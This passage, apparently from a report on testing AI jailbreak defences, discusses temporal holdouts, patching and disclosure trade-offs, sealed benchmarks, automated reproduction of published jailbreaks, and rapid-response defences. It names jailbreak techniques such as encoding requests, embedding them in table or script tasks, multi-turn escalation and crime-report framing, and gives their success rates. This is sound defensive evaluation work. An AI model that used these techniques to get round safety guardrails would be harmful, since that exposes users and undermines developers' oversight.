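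Both studies measure how well a model resists techniques that its developers could have trained on. The strategies and encodings in the Gemma search were familiar before Google released the first Gemma model, and Xu and colleagues date Franco's two methods to 2023 and 2024, long before Anthropic released the Claude models in the study. A temporal holdout excludes all such techniques, so it can't detect that an update has reopened an old weakness. Resistance to known techniques is also weak evidence that a model will resist the next one. An operator deciding whether to install an update needs results for both old and new techniques and should report them separately.

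Franco's figures can also be used to check the calculation of unfamiliarity, $U$. With tree search as the old attack and persuasion as the new one, $U$ should be close to zero, because the developers could have trained all three models on both methods. With Opus 4.8 as the earlier model and Fable 5 as the later one, $U$ is (3.00 − 8.52) − (0.42 − 5.02) = −0.92 points, which is reasonably close. With Fable 5 as the earlier model and Fable 5.1 as the later one, it is (0.42 − 5.02) − (7.63 − 8.75) = −3.48 points. That would mean that unfamiliarity with persuasion protected Fable 5, which makes no sense for a method that had been public for two years. More likely, Fable 5.1 became weaker against persuasion, the new attacker was better at it, or both.

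An error of 3.48 points is large when every rate in the comparison is below 9%. A tester can run the same check by splitting the old attacks into two groups by date and calculating $U$ for the same pair of models. If this $U$ is as large as the one for old and new attacks, the grid gives no evidence that unfamiliarity caused the gap.

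## Patching, disclosure and renewal of the held-out set

The tester now has a list of techniques that work against a system people are still using. If the tester shares the list with the developers, they can train against it, but the techniques can then no longer be used as a held-out test of later versions. Keeping the list private preserves it for testing the next version but leaves users exposed.

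Delaying a patch to keep a test clean usually does far more harm than the clean test is worth. Suppose attackers make 50 attempts a day with a new technique and 60% succeed. They get about 60 harmful answers if the patch takes two days and about 2,700 if it takes 90. In return for the delay, the tester gets one more technique for the next test, which needs 59 clean results to bring the upper bound below 5%.

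### Patching the live system and testing a copy

A team can avoid the conflict for the version under test, because the result depends only on what that version was trained on. The team saves a copy of that version, patches the live system as soon as the team learns of a technique, and runs the technique on the copy at the time set in the test plan. This should be the default for any team that controls its own defence.

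Someone has to keep a copy of the model running, which is difficult when another company hosts it. Maple and colleagues chose ten models for the MLCommons benchmark but could test only eight, because the hosting company changed its catalogue shortly after the selection.

The copy also becomes a less realistic target over time. Once the live system is patched, attackers drop the techniques the patch stops and look for ways around it. The copy then faces attacks designed for a different defence, as in a backtest. Testing each technique on the version in service just before the technique appeared reduces this problem. Either way, a technique no longer works as a held-out test for any version trained on it, so the team needs a steady supply of new ones.

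### Delaying publication

Researchers who find an attack on someone else's system can tell the developer before publishing. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes such a disclosure for a different kind of flaw, a side channel, which leaks information through a by-product of how a system runs. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied.

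A delay like this protects the users of companies that act on the warning, but it makes attacks harder to date. If the flaw had been a jailbreak, it would have counted as new in November for a model finished in mid-July, although its developer had known about it since June. The gap suggested earlier, which leaves out attacks published within three months after the dividing date, would not have excluded it. A tester who relies on such a gap should set it at six months or more.

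Some attacks never get a public date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both require non-disclosure agreements in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Public archives therefore probably lack some of the attacks that skilled people developed against the strongest defences, so a temporal holdout built from them will make those defences look better than they are.

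Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. They propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs permanently confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Even a short, dated description would be useful for a temporal holdout, since a tester could count the technique and label its mechanism.

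Anthropic has moved some way towards this for cyberattacks. The US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, after an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement and can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic and several partners are also working on a severity scale with four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. The last criterion matters for how long to delay publication, because secrecy gains little time if others will soon find the same attack.

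### Giving sealed sets to third parties

A third party can keep the attacks private and run them on every defence. Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to do this with a closed model. The pilot ran a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment that hid the test prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. The prompts came from private sets held by MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

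Prompts sent to a hosted model pass through its owner's servers, so without this arrangement a developer could learn them from the test itself. But if a sealed attack breaks the model, the third party knows about a weakness that the developer doesn't, and users remain exposed.

A developer who learns how a jailbreak technique works can generate thousands of examples and train on them, so disclosing the mechanism ends the technique's use as a clean test of that developer's later versions. Maple and colleagues recommend telling developers the general failure mechanism while protecting the individual test items, which works for a benchmark made of prompts but not for a temporal holdout, where the mechanism is the test item. The third party should therefore first test a frozen version from each developer, then tell all the developers how the technique works on the same day.

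A central reporting body would make disclosure easier. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standardised reports to the affected parties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that notifies every affected company at once and gives them a limited time to fix the flaw before publication. The clearinghouse's records would also give testers a single notification date for each technique, which they now have to piece together from private emails.

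### What MLCommons withholds, and what its result measures

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues publish their classification of attacks, their scoring rules, an overall result for each model and results for each category of attack averaged across models. They withhold the identity of the specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training on the test. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations so far.

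Only the attacks are secret; the 264 harmful requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. Maple and colleagues plan to use a private set in future releases.

Secrecy also doesn't make the attacks new. MLCommons doesn't develop its own, and some of those it uses are several years old. The researchers tried different configurations of each attack on three development models and kept the most successful. They give no dates for the individual attacks or dividing dates for the models. The rise in unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% therefore measures how much known kinds of attack weaken these models, not forward generalization.

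Three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe responses with a jailbreak than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that a model may not understand the disguised request or may recognise the form of a known jailbreak and refuse it. If a model refuses because it recognises the jailbreak, its good score is poor evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar one.

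On answers labelled by people, the benchmark's automated judge called 16.4% of unsafe answers safe and 37.9% of safe answers unsafe. If the second rate applied to the whole benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would score 37.9%, and real unsafe answers would push the score higher. Both published averages are far below that, so either the labelled answers were much harder to judge than typical benchmark answers, or the published error rates don't mean what the description says. Outsiders can't tell which, because MLCommons also withholds the judge's prompts and component models.

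### How a held-out set expires

Whether a held-out set is still valid depends on the defence being tested. Techniques that appeared from September to December 2025 are known attacks for a model finished in 2026, but they will always be a valid holdout for a frozen model with a dividing date of 31 August 2025, however many people have since read about them.

Publishing the set also exposes its prompts, which developers may train on deliberately or by accident when they collect web text. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". Withholding the prompts can keep them out of training data, but developers can still train against a technique that is already public.

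Private sets also become less reliable with use. If a developer submits ten versions of a guardrail and releases the one with the best score, the sealed attacks have influenced the choice even though the developer never saw them. The third party can limit this by accepting only one submission per release and reporting how many versions each developer has submitted.

Expired techniques are still worth keeping in a separate set to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness, as may have happened with Fable 5.1.

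### Renewing the set from published papers

To replace expired techniques, a tester has to turn new attacks into working code, which can take an engineer days or weeks. *Jailbreak Foundry* automates this work with three language-model agents. The first reads a paper and writes a detailed plan, the second turns the plan into code, and the third checks the code against the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. The researchers then run the attack under the conditions in the paper and compare its success rate with the published one. The average build took 28 minutes, so a system like this could have a new attack ready for testing on the day its paper comes out.

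The researchers reproduced 30 attacks from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025. On average, the reproduced success rates were only 0.26 points above the published ones, because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The typical error, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points, and the errors ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high.

The correction step also makes the average look better. When an attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, another agent tried to repair it, but the system has no equivalent step for attacks that scored too high. The repairs raised six attacks by an average of 8.6 points, which raised the average across all 30 by about 1.7 points. Without the repairs, the average error would have been about −1.5 points.

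Results also depend on whether the inventors have released their code. On five attacks, the system reached an average success rate of 86.3% with the inventors' code and 66.5% with only the paper, compared with a published average of 77.0%. Without the code, a new attack may look weak because the reproduction is poor, which is another reason to try every candidate on a reference model first.

The collection can serve as a starting point for a temporal holdout because its papers are dated. The researchers ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same judge and a public set of harmful requests from 2023. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.13%. Among attacks from papers dated after its release, one from October 2025 never succeeded and one from December succeeded 2% of the time. Another from October, which frames the request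 as work on a crime report, succeeded 51.1% of the time. The model's worst result, 82%, was against an attack from February 2025, before its release. An attack's age alone did not determine whether it worked, and the model's low average obscured both high success rates.

The system can renew only part of the set. It can't reproduce jailbreaks that circulate on forums without a paper, or those that companies keep confidential. The researchers also excluded attacks on images, attacks that need access to a model's internals, and papers that don't report results on either of two named datasets. They collected thirty attacks in 27 months, or about 1.1 a month, and at that rate collecting 59 attacks would take more than four years. The rate is probably low mostly because of the researchers' selection rules, not a shortage of new attacks, so faster coding alone won't solve the problem.

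The researchers acknowledge that automation also makes published attacks easier to misuse. A developer can train on the output as easily as a tester can test with it, so an attack published as working code may stop being useful as a held-out test sooner.

### Measuring how fast a defence recovers

Dated attacks can also show how long a technique keeps working after it appears, even if the defence was built with knowledge of it. Companies disagree about how quickly they can fix jailbreaks. Google, which has no disclosure programme for them, says that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

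Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested methods of this kind in *Rapid Response*, using six jailbreak techniques. These included encoding the request, placing it inside a task such as completing a table or a script, and building up to it gradually over a conversation. For each technique, the defence received one or more successful examples, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of them with different harmful requests. The researchers then compared five ways of using these imitations to update the defence, such as writing filters for suspicious text patterns and retraining a guardrail.

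After each update, they measured how often new attempts with the same technique succeeded, how often an unseen variant succeeded, and how many ordinary user messages the system refused. A variant might use a different code in an encoding attack, or more examples in an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers.

Retraining the guardrail worked best. With one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the techniques it had seen and by 93.6% for the variants, with little increase in refusals of ordinary messages. Without imitations, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both groups, compared with 1.3% when the language model wrote 1,000 imitations per technique. Text filters also did well on the techniques they had seen but lost much more of their effect on the variants.

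These figures come from three models available in 2024. The variants simulate how attackers might adapt, but the researchers designed them alongside the originals and all six techniques were already public, so this is not a temporal holdout. The low refusal rate may be partly because the harmless training messages came from the same collection as the test messages.

The benchmark measures how much a defence learns from an example, but not how many days it takes to recover. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify successful jailbreaks, but finding them may take longer than fixing them. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours for an update, for instance, begins only after staff have confirmed a threat. Automatically retraining a detector on its own labels can remove some of the human work, but it depends on new attacks resembling old ones.

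A tester can measure the full delay by running each dated technique on a series of saved versions. Suppose a technique became public on 3 March and the team saved a version every week:

| Version saved on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 March | 62% |
| 8 March | 60% |
| 15 March | 58% |
| 22 March | 4% |

If the team counts a technique as fixed when its success rate falls below 5%, the fix took between 12 and 19 days. The first row shows forward generalization, because that version predates the technique, and the other rows show recovery. The tester should also run a variant of the attack and a set of harmless messages on the 22 March version, as Peng and colleagues did, to check that the patch covers more than the original wording and doesn't block ordinary users.

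A defence can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose each new technique brings 50 attempts a day until the company fixes it:

| | New techniques succeed | Time to fix | Harmful answers per technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10% | 60 days | 300 |
| Company B | 40% | 3 days | 60 |

Company B gives out far fewer harmful answers, so it does better against casual misuse, where each answer does limited harm. Company A is safer against someone who needs only one answer and asks on the first day. Peng and colleagues similarly warn that rapid response may not be enough if a single harmful output can cause substantial damage. A combined score would hide this difference, so a report should give the success rate of new techniques and the time to fix them separately.

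Techniques that no saved version stops have no recovery time. Leaving them out of the average would make the company look faster at patching than it is, so the report should list them as still open, with the number of days since each became public.
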